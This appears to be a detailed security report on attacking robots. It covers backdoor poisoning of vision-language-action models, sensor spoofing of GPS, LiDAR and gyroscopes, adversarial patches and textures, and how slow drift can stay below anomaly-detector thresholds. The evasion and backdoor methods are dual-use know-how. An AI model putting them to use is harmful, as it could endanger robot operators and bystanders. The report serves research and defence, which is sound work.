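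In simulation, the models completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of runs on average, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method. With the earlier methods, the arm nearly always approached the object but often failed to carry it to the plate and set it down properly. Without the trigger, the models' success rate on their normal tasks averaged 3.8 percentage points below published figures for clean models.

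Huang and colleagues also tested a real arm, an AgileX PiPER, on four tasks such as putting a toy apple in a bowl. For each task they used 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. The arm completed only 62.5% of the normal tasks after clean training and 60% after poisoned training. When the trigger, a blue cup, was on the table, it completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials.

The reported 90% failure rate on the arm's normal task in trials with the cup overstates the effect of the backdoor, because the arm already failed 40% of the time without the cup. The results do not include a clean-trained real arm with the cup in view, so some of the extra failures could be due to distraction. The 46 completed trials are better evidence, since an arm is unlikely to put the wrong object neatly on a plate by accident.

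The attack was also harder than the two poisoned demonstrations suggest. The attacker had full access to the model, used it to design the trigger, and controlled the training so that the clean examples would not outweigh the poisoned ones. In one simulated test, the attack worked in 86.4% of runs under these conditions, but in only 20.4% when the researchers did not adjust the trigger's appearance and position. A supplier who can only slip two files into a large collection would probably succeed much less often.

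Zhang and colleagues tested an attack closer to what a malicious supplier or trainer could carry out. They changed five of the training demonstrations, a tenth of the total, and otherwise trained the robot in the usual way. Two real industrial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, sorted screws by colour and packed workshop items. The changed demonstrations were meant to make the arm drop what it was carrying when an ordinary workshop object lay in a certain place. It did so in 36 of 40 trials with this trigger, and completed its normal task in 37 of 40 trials without it. The model worked from camera images and took no spoken or written instructions, so this was not a test of a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

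| Attack | Tested on | Normal task completed without trigger | Result with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*, OpenVLA variants | Simulation | 93–100% | Normal task completed in 0–5% |
| *BadVLA*, SpatialVLA | Simulation | 70% | Normal task completed in 0% |
| Huang and colleagues, four VLAs | Simulation | 72–93% (model averages) | Attacker's task completed in 75–80% (model averages) |
| Huang and colleagues, one VLA | Real arm | 48 of 80 | Attacker's task completed in 46 of 80 |
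| Zhang and colleagues, camera-based model | Two real arms | 37 of 40 | Item dropped in 36 of 40 |

The 36 drops in 40 trials show that the attack works on real machines, although ten trials for each arm and task are too few to give a precise rate. The movement also stayed within the arms' normal limits. Zhang and colleagues point out that a safety system which checks speed, force and joint position could fail to stop the attack, because the arm is allowed to drop a screw.

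### Why a backdoor is hard to find or remove

Retraining the model on clean data does not reliably remove the attack. In a simulated test by Huang and colleagues, retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 73.4%, while success at the normal tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. On Zhang and colleagues' sorting task, the attack still worked in three or four of five trials after retraining. Clean data contains no trigger, so training on it does little to change the model's response to one.

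Zhang and colleagues had better results with a filter that removes suspicious objects outside the work area from the image before the model receives it. The robot then completed its task in all five trials with the trigger present, but they also report one successful attack without reconciling the two figures. The filter depends on the trigger being in the background. An attacker could put the trigger on the screw itself, which the filter has to leave visible.

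A company could instead inspect the demonstrations before using them. This would probably catch the dropped screws if someone watched every recording, and it might catch the nurse's lift if the viewer knew enough about nursing. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes a supplier who can get past such an inspection. The supplier targets a world model, which predicts the results of a robot's actions and which companies use to generate more training examples. The supplier's recordings look safe, and a robot trained directly on them works safely. The harmful behaviour appears only in the examples that the world model generates from them, so the company would have to inspect those as well.

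## How can a robot's sensors be made to report something false?

An attacker can spoof a robot's sensor by sending it radio waves, light or sound that the sensor cannot distinguish from what it normally measures. The robot then acts sensibly on a wrong reading. The attacker can wait until the robot is in front of him, whereas a supplier who wants to plant a backdoor has to reach the robot's training data long before the attack.

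The Register's *Want to bring down that pesky drone?* (2017) reports a talk by Yongdae Kim, a security researcher at the South Korean university KAIST. Kim distinguished between passive and active sensors. Passive sensors, such as gyroscopes, measure what is already around them, while active sensors, such as radar, send out a signal and measure what comes back. He showed that an attacker can fool both kinds with equipment as simple as a loudspeaker or a laser pointer.

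### What each sensor assumes

A satellite-positioning receiver, such as a GPS unit, picks up radio signals that carry the time each satellite sent them. Multiplying a signal's travel time by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. According to New Atlas, signals from four satellites are enough to locate a receiver to within about five metres. The calculation is reliable only if the signals came from the satellites. When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, civil satellite signals had no encryption or authentication and their format was public, so a suitable transmitter could imitate them.

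A LiDAR fires a laser pulse and times the echo. If the echo takes a time Δt and c is the speed of light, the distance is:

d = c × Δt / 2

The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo that arrives after 100 billionths of a second means the object is 15 metres away. The formula is valid only if the light reaching the detector is the LiDAR's own pulse. If an attacker's pulse arrives 20 billionths of a second before the real echo and the LiDAR accepts it, the object appears 3 metres closer than it is.

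Ultrasonic sensors, which many cleaning robots and cars use at short range, make the same calculation with sound. They treat any matching sound they detect as their own echo.

A gyroscope measures how fast something is turning. The cheap ones in drones contain a tiny vibrating mass on a chip. Turning the drone pushes the mass sideways, and the electronics convert that movement into a rate of turn. Sound at the chip's resonant frequency, the frequency at which it shakes most easily, can move the mass in the same way, so the gyroscope can report a turn that isn't happening. Kim told CIO that some gyroscopes resonate at frequencies too high for people to hear, while others resonate within the audible range.

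A camera measures the light arriving from each direction, and the robot's software treats this light as a picture of the scene. A bright light aimed into the lens can hide part of the view. A subtler attack exploits optical flow, which estimates movement from how the ground's texture shifts between images. If someone projects a moving pattern onto the floor below a hovering drone, the software may attribute the movement to the drone and steer to correct a drift that does not exist. The camera records the pattern accurately, so this attack is similar to those that use printed images and patches. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, lists optical flow among the main targets of camera spoofing, along with face and object recognition.

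### The yacht trial

In June 2013, Bhatti, Humphreys and their colleagues used false GPS signals to steer the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht, after being invited aboard to try the experiment. According to their university, UT Austin, the yacht was in international waters about 30 miles off Italy, and the spoofing device was about the size of a briefcase. The device received the real signals through an antenna on the upper deck and sent counterfeits to the ship's antennas above the bridge. The counterfeits started faint and gradually overpowered the real signals without setting off an alarm.

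The researchers first made the yacht's reported position drift sideways at half a metre per second, which could pass for the effect of an ocean current. The captain had to keep the reported position within 200 metres of a planned line, so he steered against the apparent drift. Each correction brought the reported position back near the line but moved the yacht itself further away. Once the yacht was 200 metres off the line, the researchers increased the false drift to two metres per second. They stopped the drift at 700 metres, and the yacht continued parallel to its planned course while its instruments showed it on the line.

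The transmitter was aboard the target ship, a few steps from the antennas, and the crew was cooperating. The trial therefore shows how false signals affect a ship's course once they arrive, but not how hard it would be to deliver them from another vessel. The attacker also has to know the ship's true position throughout, which Bhatti and Humphreys consider easy because ships routinely track one another by radar. A person corrected the course in this trial, but an autopilot that follows a track would have made the same corrections.

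### Sound against drone gyroscopes

A drone relies on its gyroscope to stay level. In the control loop that KAIST System Security Lab describes, the gyroscope's reading goes to a program that estimates the drone's tilt. The controller compares this estimate with the target tilt and changes the rotors' speed. If the reading shows a turn that never happened, the controller corrects for it and tips a level drone over.

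In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues tested in 2015 whether sound could disrupt gyroscopes. Discover reported that they played sounds to 15 types of gyroscope from four manufacturers, and that seven resonated and gave wrong readings. When they played the right sound through a speaker attached to a drone flying in a test chamber, the drone quickly dropped to the ground. According to DIY Drones, a hobbyists' site, they tested two drones and only one fell.

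The researchers also said that a 140-decibel sound could bring down a drone from about 40 metres. Their test used a speaker attached to the drone, so it does not establish that range, and an attacker would have to aim a dangerously loud sound at a moving target. The result also depends on the drone's chip, since eight of the 15 types did not resonate. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from a KAIST team, covers how to recover from an acoustic attack as well as how to cause one.

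### LiDAR, old and new

For years, researchers tested LiDAR spoofing almost entirely on one device, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) studied nine devices, six of them from a newer generation.

To make a false object appear, an attacker has to predict when the LiDAR will fire and time their own pulses to match. Researchers did this with the VLP-16 from two to ten metres away. They injected more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees of its field of view and could arrange them in the shape of a car or a person. Earlier attacks used about 200 points and relied on recognition software that would accept a sparse cluster as a car. The improved equipment could inject enough points to imitate a real car close in front, which produces about 2,000.

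The team could choose the shape formed by the false points on only one of the seven devices measured, the VLP-16. An older model, the VLP-32c, fires two pulses at once, so false points appeared in pairs at equal distances. Four newer devices fire at slightly random times, and another marks its pulses with a fingerprint, apparently a particular gap between two spikes of light. Manufacturers added these features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, but they also prevent an attacker from predicting the next pulse. An error of Δt in the attacker's timing moves a false point by c × Δt / 2. The shift was up to 5.3 metres on the Helios and 45 metres on the Horizon, enough to scatter the points of a false car.

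Hiding a real object is easier because the attacker does not have to predict anything. The attacker sends pulses at the LiDAR more often than it fires its own, so a false pulse interferes with nearly every measurement. The real points then jump to random distances or disappear.

| Device | Feature that hinders prediction | False points injected | Real points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
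| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | None, but fires in pairs | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | About 19,200 |
| L515 | Random timing | 321 | About 206,000 |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 |
| XT32 | Fingerprint | 113 | 113 |

The team had no laser to match the OS1-32's unusual wavelength, so its low figures do not show that it is secure. The XT32's fingerprint gave real protection against flooding, although some random pulses had the right gap by chance. In an outdoor flooding test, recognition software from Apollo, a self-driving system, failed to detect five real cars for more than ten seconds.

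Sato and colleagues then used a mathematical model of the attacks to test recognition programs on recorded street scenes. Five programs detected a false car in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, but their averages fell to between 16% and 34% with it. The program's training also affected the results. One trained on the nuScenes dataset detected the false car every time, even with random timing, because it could recognise a car from as few as ten points.

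This sensitivity also explains why fingerprinting reduced the success of attacks that add a false car by only 3%, but of attacks that hide a real car by 63%. A hundred stray points can be enough for the program to detect a car, while a real car can lose a hundred points and still be recognised. A program that can detect cars when points are missing will also tend to detect cars that aren't there, so adjusting its sensitivity cannot solve both problems.

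### What attacks on current LiDARs have added

Recent work has moved from making robots detect false objects to making them miscalculate their own position. Many robots find their position by matching LiDAR scans to a map, which researchers usually call SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a way to find the places on a route where false LiDAR points would disturb this matching most. In trials on real ground vehicles, the attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical traffic lane, in all three positioning programs tested.

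Earlier attacks often failed in streets and rooms full of distinct shapes, because the matching program had more features to work with. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) overcame much of this protection in *D-SLAMSpoof* by changing the false points over time in a coordinated pattern.

An attacker may be able to deceive a LiDAR without using a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors to redirect the LiDAR's own pulses, so that the sensor measures the length of a false path. The real-world tests covered only one family of spinning LiDARs, at low speed and in clear, dry weather. Rain could change what the mirrors reflect.

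*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) argues that spoofing is hard to sustain against a moving target because it requires precise aim, close timing and continuous contact with the sensor. The paper presents malware inside the LiDAR as an alternative, and stressing the drawbacks of outside attacks helps its case. It is probably right about aim and contact, but timing is less of an obstacle than it suggests, since Sato's team flooded newer LiDARs without any synchronisation. A delivery robot waiting at a kerb is also an easier target than a passing car.

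### From a false reading to a wrong movement

A robot does not normally accept a position reading as it stands. It has a state estimator, a program that first predicts where the robot should be from its last position and speed. The difference between the reading and this prediction is the residual:

residual = reading − prediction

The estimator then moves part of the way from the prediction towards the reading:

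new estimate = prediction + gain × residual

The gain is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the sensor is precise compared with the prediction. A Kalman filter, a widely used estimator, calculates the gain from the expected errors in the sensor reading and the prediction.

Suppose a delivery robot is in the middle of a pavement with the road on its right. A false GPS reading puts it three metres to the left of its predicted position. With a gain of 0.25, the position estimate moves 0.75 metres to the left. The robot's software plans a path back to the middle, and the robot follows it. Since the robot was already in the middle, it ends up 0.75 metres closer to the road.

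One large residual might be a reflection off a building, so an alarm needs a way to combine several. The cumulative-sum test keeps a running total, S, which starts at zero. After each reading, S becomes:

the larger of 0 and S + |residual| − b

The bars mean that the direction of the residual doesn't affect the test. The number b allows for ordinary error, and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold. In this example, b is 0.5 metres and the threshold is 5 metres.

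| Constant residual | S after readings 1, 2 and 3 | Alarm | Shift in the estimate, with a gain of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.5, 5.0, 7.5 | Third reading | 2.25 m by the alarm |
| 0.4 m | 0, 0, 0 | Never | 10 m after 100 readings |

The three-metre residual adds 2.5 metres to S at each reading, so S equals the threshold at the second reading and exceeds it at the third. The 0.4-metre residual is smaller than the allowance, so S stays at zero, but the residual still moves the estimate by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 metres at every reading. The attacker keeps each false position 0.4 metres beyond the robot's latest prediction. With one reading a second, he can move a robot ten metres in under two minutes, enough to take it off the pavement.

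The fastest steady drift that never adds to S is the gain multiplied by b, here 0.125 metres per reading. An attacker can also use up the threshold without exceeding it, so over n readings the largest shift he can cause without an alarm is:

gain × (n × b + threshold)

After 100 readings that is 0.25 × (50 + 5), or 13.75 metres. The threshold accounts for only 1.25 metres of this. Lowering the threshold helps the alarm detect crude attacks sooner but does little to limit a patient attacker.

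Lowering b limits the attacker. With b at 0.3 metres, his 0.4-metre residual adds 0.1 metres to S at each reading and causes an alarm at the 51st, when the estimate is 5.1 metres off. But a receiver whose readings were usually 0.4 metres out would set off the same alarm without any attack. The attacker could also avoid the alarm by reducing his residual to 0.3 metres, though he would then need 134 readings instead of 100 to move the robot ten metres.

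A test that tracks the direction of errors would do better in this example, because ordinary errors tend to fall on both sides while the attacker's all fall on one. But wind, a sloping pavement or a worn wheel can also push a robot the same way for minutes at a time. On the yacht, the researchers disguised their attack as the effect of an ocean current.

### Can a better prediction expose the attack?

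Choi and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a robotic vehicle should check its sensor readings against a model of how it should move, based on its physical properties, its control program and the laws of physics. More accurate predictions make it harder for an attacker to pass off false data as ordinary error. Dash and colleagues responded in 2019 with stealthy attacks on vehicles that use such models, in which the false data differ too little from the prediction to trigger an alarm.

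A precise physics model makes b smaller but cannot make it zero, because a drone meets gusts and a delivery robot carries loads of unknown weight over wet ground. If engineers set b high enough to avoid false alarms on a windy day, an attacker has more room to falsify sensor readings undetected on a calm day.

Bhatti and Humphreys predicted the yacht's movement from its compass and speed, with an allowance for current and wind. Their detector squared the residual, which is the difference between the predicted and reported positions, and divided it by its expected variation, so the same error counted for more when the prediction was precise. They also had to choose how often to run the test, because a slow drift would produce only a tiny residual each time if the tests were too frequent, and an attacker could finish between tests if they were too far apart.

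For a safe corridor of 200 metres on either side, the best interval was about 250 seconds. A ship drifting at half a metre per second leaves that corridor in about 400 seconds, so the detector gets only one or two chances to catch it. The researchers ran the detector on the recorded data with five starting times. It missed the slow stage in all five runs and caught the faster stage before the ship was 700 metres off in four of them. The ship's speed log was broken during the trial, so they assumed a constant speed of 15 knots, but their theory also predicted that the worst slow attack, averaged over possible starting times, had about a 90% chance of taking the ship out of the corridor undetected.

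A wider corridor gives the detector more time. In an example set for one false alarm a month, the worst-case chance of missing the attack was 67% with a limit of three kilometres and close to zero beyond seven kilometres. This kind of detection is therefore useful in the open sea but weak near a harbour, where precise positions matter most. A robot on a pavement two metres wide has better short-range sensors than a ship, but much less room for error.

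A vision-language-action model (VLA) may not produce a readable world state, so a robot that runs on one may also need an ordinary state estimator for such a test. Liu and colleagues list world-state integrity among the less explored topics in the security of robots run by large AI models.

### Comparing independent sensors

A second sensor helps only if the attacker cannot fool it with the same signal. A shipping accident showed why one sensor should be checked against another. In June 1995, the cable to a GPS antenna came loose on the cruise liner *Royal Majesty*. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known one using only direction and speed. The crew did not notice, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket after drifting 31 kilometres off course.

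Shipbuilders then made lost signals more obvious on the bridge and fitted second receivers as standard. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that neither change would stop a spoofer, because no signal goes missing and both receivers get the same false one. Comparing radar echoes from the coast with a chart would be a better check, because the echoes do not depend on GPS. But many crews do not trust this check, since tides and imprecise charts often cause a mismatch when nothing is wrong.

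An inertial sensor is an obvious check on LiDAR because it measures the robot's acceleration and turning and does not respond to laser light. Nagata and colleagues built a defence that compares the LiDAR position with dead reckoning from inertial readings. They report that it accurately detected spoofing, including their own improved attack, and reduced the resulting drift. The defence is attractive because many robots already carry an inertial sensor. But small inertial errors add up, so the comparison is precise over seconds and less precise over minutes. An attacker who shifts the LiDAR position slowly enough may still go undetected.

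The robot also needs a rule for what to do when two sensors disagree. According to *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review that traces false readings through to their physical effects, several LiDAR attacks depend on whether the software gives LiDAR more weight than other sensors. If it does, hiding a car from the LiDAR can lead to a collision even when the camera sees the car clearly. Braking whenever either sensor detects an obstacle would protect the robot against objects hidden from one sensor, but anyone able to create a false object in one sensor could stop it. Requiring both sensors to agree would prevent this, but an attacker could then hide a real obstacle by fooling only one of them. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, list the fragility of such sensor combinations among the problems that researchers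 have overlooked.

For a heavy vehicle near pedestrians, braking when either sensor reports an obstacle seems the better choice, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a collision. This is less clear on a fast road, because the car behind may not stop in time.

Engineers can also check the signal before it becomes a reading. Real GPS signals come from satellites all over the sky, while a single spoofer sends all its signals from one place. A receiver with two antennas can detect the difference, and Bhatti and Humphreys thought this especially promising for ships, which have room for the equipment. This check does not depend on how fast the false position moves, so a slow drift is no harder to detect.

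The equivalent for LiDAR is to make pulses harder to imitate. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes early proposals to randomly vary the direction and shape of pulses. The tests on newer devices support the general idea, but Sato's team warn that it is difficult to design a more complex fingerprint while keeping the laser safe for eyes.

### Recovering without the suspect sensor

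A ground robot can stop after an alarm, although an attacker who can trigger alarms can then easily use it to block a pavement. A drone in the air does not have this option, and it cannot keep flying with its gyroscope switched off.

A robot that works in the same place every day can rely on its memory of that place when its sensors are unreliable. Wang, Tok and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Autonomous Service Robots through Fuzzing, Detection, and Mitigation*, tested this with an iRobot Create 2, a programmable cleaning robot, fitted with an ultrasonic distance sensor. They replaced the sensor's values in software, so they did not test whether a false sound could produce the same readings. The control program rejected their first false values, which jumped about at random. They then sent values that rose smoothly as the robot approached a wall, as if the obstacle were a pet walking away.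 These plausible values caused the intended harm, such as a collision, in up to 93.3% of attempts.

The defence used a record of obstacles from earlier cleaning rounds. If the record showed a wall where the sensor now showed open space, the robot steered by the record instead of the sensor. It finished its tasks with an overall loss of 4.1% in working efficiency. This defence suits a room where little changes, because the record does not include new obstacles, such as a suitcase someone has just left there. A robot that steers by such a record among people should therefore move slowly and still have a bumper or another working sensor.

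Recovering the data from a flooded LiDAR is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that flooding leaves the points close to random noise, with nothing to show which are real. The paper proposes reconstructing the scene from the data used to compute the points, which is the full record of light reaching the detector over time. This requires a LiDAR that makes the full record available.

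Dead reckoning can keep a robot moving for a short time without LiDAR or GPS. If its error grows by two metres for every 100 metres travelled, the robot may be able to reach a safe place to stop, but it should not try to complete a delivery across town. The operator also has to know that the robot has switched to dead reckoning. The *Royal Majesty*'s fallback worked as intended, but the ship ran aground because the crew thought they were looking at GPS positions.

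By the time a slow attack sets off the alarm, the robot's position estimate is already wrong, by 5.1 metres in the example with b at 0.3 metres. If the robot then ignores GPS and continues by dead reckoning from that estimate, it keeps the error. It has to recalculate its position from data recorded before the attack began, if it can tell when that was, or stop until it recognises a landmark that the attacker could not have moved.

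## How can real objects and images mislead a robot's recognition?

In 2021, Colledanchise replaced a fire extinguisher with a printed picture of one. The camera received no false signal and recorded the sheet of paper accurately, but Google's image-recognition service labelled it a fire extinguisher (94%). Colledanchise imagined an arsonist who replaces a building's extinguishers with printouts, so that a surveillance robot notices nothing wrong, and then starts a fire.

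The service also labelled the image "orange" (87%), "coquelicot" (a poppy red, 81%) and "cylinder" (80%). These scores can add up to more than 100% because several labels can apply to one picture. "Fire extinguisher" is arguably a correct label for a picture of a fire extinguisher, so the service may not have made a mistake. The robot would be wrong, however, to treat the label as proof that a working extinguisher is there.

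If a printout fools a robot in its only trial, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 100% (95% confidence interval). The trial also can't show whether the printout would fool a robot that passed it at an angle or in poor light.

### How an attacker designs an adversarial object

The printout would look like a fire extinguisher to a person too, at least from across a room. Other adversarial objects carry patterns that mean nothing to people but cause large errors in the software. An attacker finds such a pattern with an optimisation program, which changes the pattern a little at a time and keeps the changes that increase the error.

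Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the attacker's aim for a printed patch roughly as follows:

δ* = arg max E[J(P(x, δ, T); π)], where the area of δ is less than ρ

Here δ is a candidate pattern and δ* is the one the attacker seeks. The camera image x shows the robot's task without the patch. T is a random change to the patch's position, rotation or slant, and P pastes the changed patch into the image. The robot's model, π, then chooses a movement, and J measures how wrong that movement is. E is the average over many images and random changes, and "arg max" means the pattern that makes this average largest. The limit ρ stops the patch from covering the whole scene.

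The random changes matter because a robot rarely sees an object twice from the same place. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) colour the whole surface of an object instead of adding a flat patch, and they also vary the distance, brightness, contrast and blur. Suppose one pattern causes an error of 10 from the front and 0 from the side, while another causes an error of 6 from both. The first averages 5 and the second averages 6, so the attacker would choose the second.

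To calculate J, the attacker needs the model or at least its outputs. With a copy of the model, he can work out which change to each part of the pattern will increase the error fastest. Without one, he can try patterns and watch the results. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) used this method to design a patterned ball whose presence in the workspace disrupts a robot. The attacker can also design the pattern on a public model and hope that it works on the robot's own. Researchers call this transfer, and it is often the only option against a commercial product.

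### From altered stop signs to cars on sale

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues showed that stickers on a stop sign could make image-recognition software misread it, though people could still recognise it. Li and colleagues list this among the attacks designed with full access to the model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. The researchers claimed this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

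Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such results held for several cars. They drove four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 towards stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. The signs carried patterns from three published methods, including Eykholt's, each designed on two different research models. Not every car could read both signs, so the team tested 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, three times each.

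In 28 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign in all three runs. In the other two, both with the stop sign and the same car, the attack worked every time. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% when the original teams tested their patterns on unfamiliar research models.

With only three runs, a pattern that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 71%. The team also drove at only 5 mph, on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. But poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the result. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because none of the original teams had released their code, but the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on research models.

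The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes the total sales of five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four.

Results on research models were a poor guide even to which attack would work on the cars. The most successful method had fooled research models it was not designed on 89.8% of the time, but it did not fool any of the cars. Eykholt's method had succeeded only 18.9% of the time on such models, but one of its patterns fooled a car in all three runs. A pattern exploits the features that the model it was designed on relies on, such as a certain combination of edges and colours, and a manufacturer's system may rely on different features.

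Some cars also remember signs they have detected, which makes it harder to hide a sign from them. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for between one and three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a stop sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once.

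If the car has n chances to detect the sign, and the attack works with probability p at each, the chances of success are:

hiding a real sign: pⁿ

adding a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten images, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time hides it in all ten only 35% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time creates at least one 65% of the time. These figures assume the images are independent, but consecutive images are nearly alike, so the true figures would be less extreme. Still, when Wang and colleagues re-examined published hiding attacks and took memory into account, some success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even where the attacker had full access to the model.

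Memory does not explain all the failed attacks, though. The one car without memory also recognised every altered stop sign, and the car that the attacks fooled had memory.

### From a wrong label to a wrong movement

These tests measured what each car displayed to the driver, not whether it braked. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model-level failures, in which the recognition software gives a wrong output, from system-level failures, in which the vehicle violates its safety or functional requirements. Many model-level failures never become system-level ones, and the researchers attribute this largely to physical properties such as how hard the car can brake, how fast it can steer and where its sensors sit.

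Suppose a car approaches a stop line at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h. It takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, so it travels 7 metres before it brakes and 14 metres while braking. If an attack hides the stop sign until the car is 25 metres away, the car can still stop in time, even if the software missed the sign in every earlier image. At twice the speed, the car needs 70 metres to stop, so the same attack would send it far past the line.

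The share of images in which an attack works is a poor measure of danger, because the distance at which it works matters more. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), researchers ran three well-known attacks against four object detectors with the tracking, planning and control software included. The attacks had limitations that kept them from affecting the vehicle much. The researchers then designed a new attack, SysAdv, that takes the whole system into account, so the weak results of older attacks don't prove that the vehicles are safe.

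Tracking software can help either the robot or its attacker. It follows an object from one image to the next and fills in brief gaps, so a pedestrian whom the robot fails to recognise for a fraction of a second may stay in its world state. But tracking also estimates movement, so if a parked car seems to slide sideways in a few images, the tracker may keep predicting that it is moving out of the way. Li and colleagues describe an attack called Tracker Hijacking that causes lasting errors by altering only a few images, although its designers altered them digitally and did not use a real object.

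The camera's position also affects whether an attack works. A camera behind a car's windscreen and one on a knee-high delivery robot capture the same sign from different angles, and the sign leaves their view at different distances. A pattern designed for the car may therefore have little effect on the delivery robot.

### Patches and textures against VLAs

A vision-language-action model (VLA) may have no separate tracker or planner to limit the effect of a recognition error. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri consider such designs riskier for this reason in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*.

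Lu and colleagues designed their patch on OpenVLA, then tested it on other models without information about their internal workings. Their method, UPA-RFAS, makes the model give more weight to the patch and less to the objects that the instruction refers to. They placed the patch, which filled about 5% of the camera image, where it would not cover any of the objects.

The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up and placing objects, with 400 trials for each model. OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.25% of tasks without the patch and 5.75% with it. This model is a retrained version of OpenVLA, so the patch had transferred only to a closely related model. On π0, which has a different architecture and training data, success fell from 92% to 86%.

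In a test on OpenVLA itself, the model completed 76.5% of tasks normally, 71.7% with a patch of random noise, and 0.5% with the designed patch. This is evidence that the failures come mainly from the patch's design, rather than from having any odd square in the picture.

The results that Lu and colleagues label "physical" come from patches that they designed on images of real robots and then tested in simulation. With such a patch, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 40.25% of tasks. Their test on a real robot covered three tasks, repeated three times, and the robot failed every time. This shows that the patch can work outside a simulator, but the test was too small to give a reliable failure rate.

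In *Tex3D*, the attacker changes the colouring of the object the robot has to handle, but not its shape. Chen and colleagues tested four models on LIBERO, with 50 trials per task.

| Attack, all in simulation | Model tested | Tasks completed normally | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch designed on OpenVLA (Lu and colleagues) | OpenVLA-OFT | 98.25% | 5.75% |
| Patch designed on OpenVLA (Lu and colleagues) | π0 | 92% | 86% |
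| Texture designed on the tested model (Chen and colleagues) | OpenVLA | 75.9% | 11.9% |
| Texture designed on the tested model (Chen and colleagues) | OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 24.0% |
| Texture designed on the tested model (Chen and colleagues) | π0 | 95.4% | 28.2% |
| Texture designed on the tested model (Chen and colleagues) | π0.5 | 97.2% | 30.7% |
| Texture designed on OpenVLA (Chen and colleagues) | π0 | 95.4% | 60.3% |

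Random noise on the object's surface raised the failure rate by only 2 to 7 percentage points on average, so the texture's design causes most of the added failures. The texture also carried over from OpenVLA to π0 better than the patch did. This may be because the robot has to look at the object it is picking up, while it can learn to ignore a square at the edge of the table. But the two teams ran different tests, so the comparison is rough.

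Chen and colleagues then 3D-printed the objects and tested them on a real robot arm, a Franka Emika Panda with a single camera, running 100 trials for each task. The arm failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials with the designed textures and in 40.8% to 50.8% with ordinary flat patches. These rates include any trials that the arm would have failed anyway. The results are still much stronger evidence than a handful of filmed failures, and they suggest that the threat to real arms is serious when the attacker can study the model and supply the object.

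Most of these figures measure only whether the robot failed. Chen and colleagues also tried to steer the simulated arm towards a different target, and its movements came close to the ones they had chosen. But the success rate they give for this attack is also the share of tasks that failed, so it does not show how often the arm finished what the attacker wanted.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues designed a patch from only the opening moments of a task. They report that it kept working for the rest of the task in simulation and on real robots. The patches in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) look natural, so a person is less likely to remove them. The attacks considered here all use objects that the camera records correctly. Phantom Menace, another attack on VLAs, instead aims patterns of light at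 the camera, so the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) groups it with false physical signals.

### How one wrong movement leads to the next

A robot arm makes hundreds of small movements to complete even a simple task. *VLAGuard* (2026) argues that an arm under attack can still recognise an object but fail to grip it, because it has lost the exact position it needs.

Suppose an arm is reaching for a cup and a patch shifts its first movement slightly to the left. The camera now shows the cup further to the right of the gripper than it should be. A good model will correct for this, but the patch is still in view and interferes with the correction too. If the arm drifts far enough, the scene may no longer resemble anything in the model's training data, and its choices may get worse even without the patch. A simple formula shows how much depends on the robot's ability to correct itself:

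next error = k × current error + d

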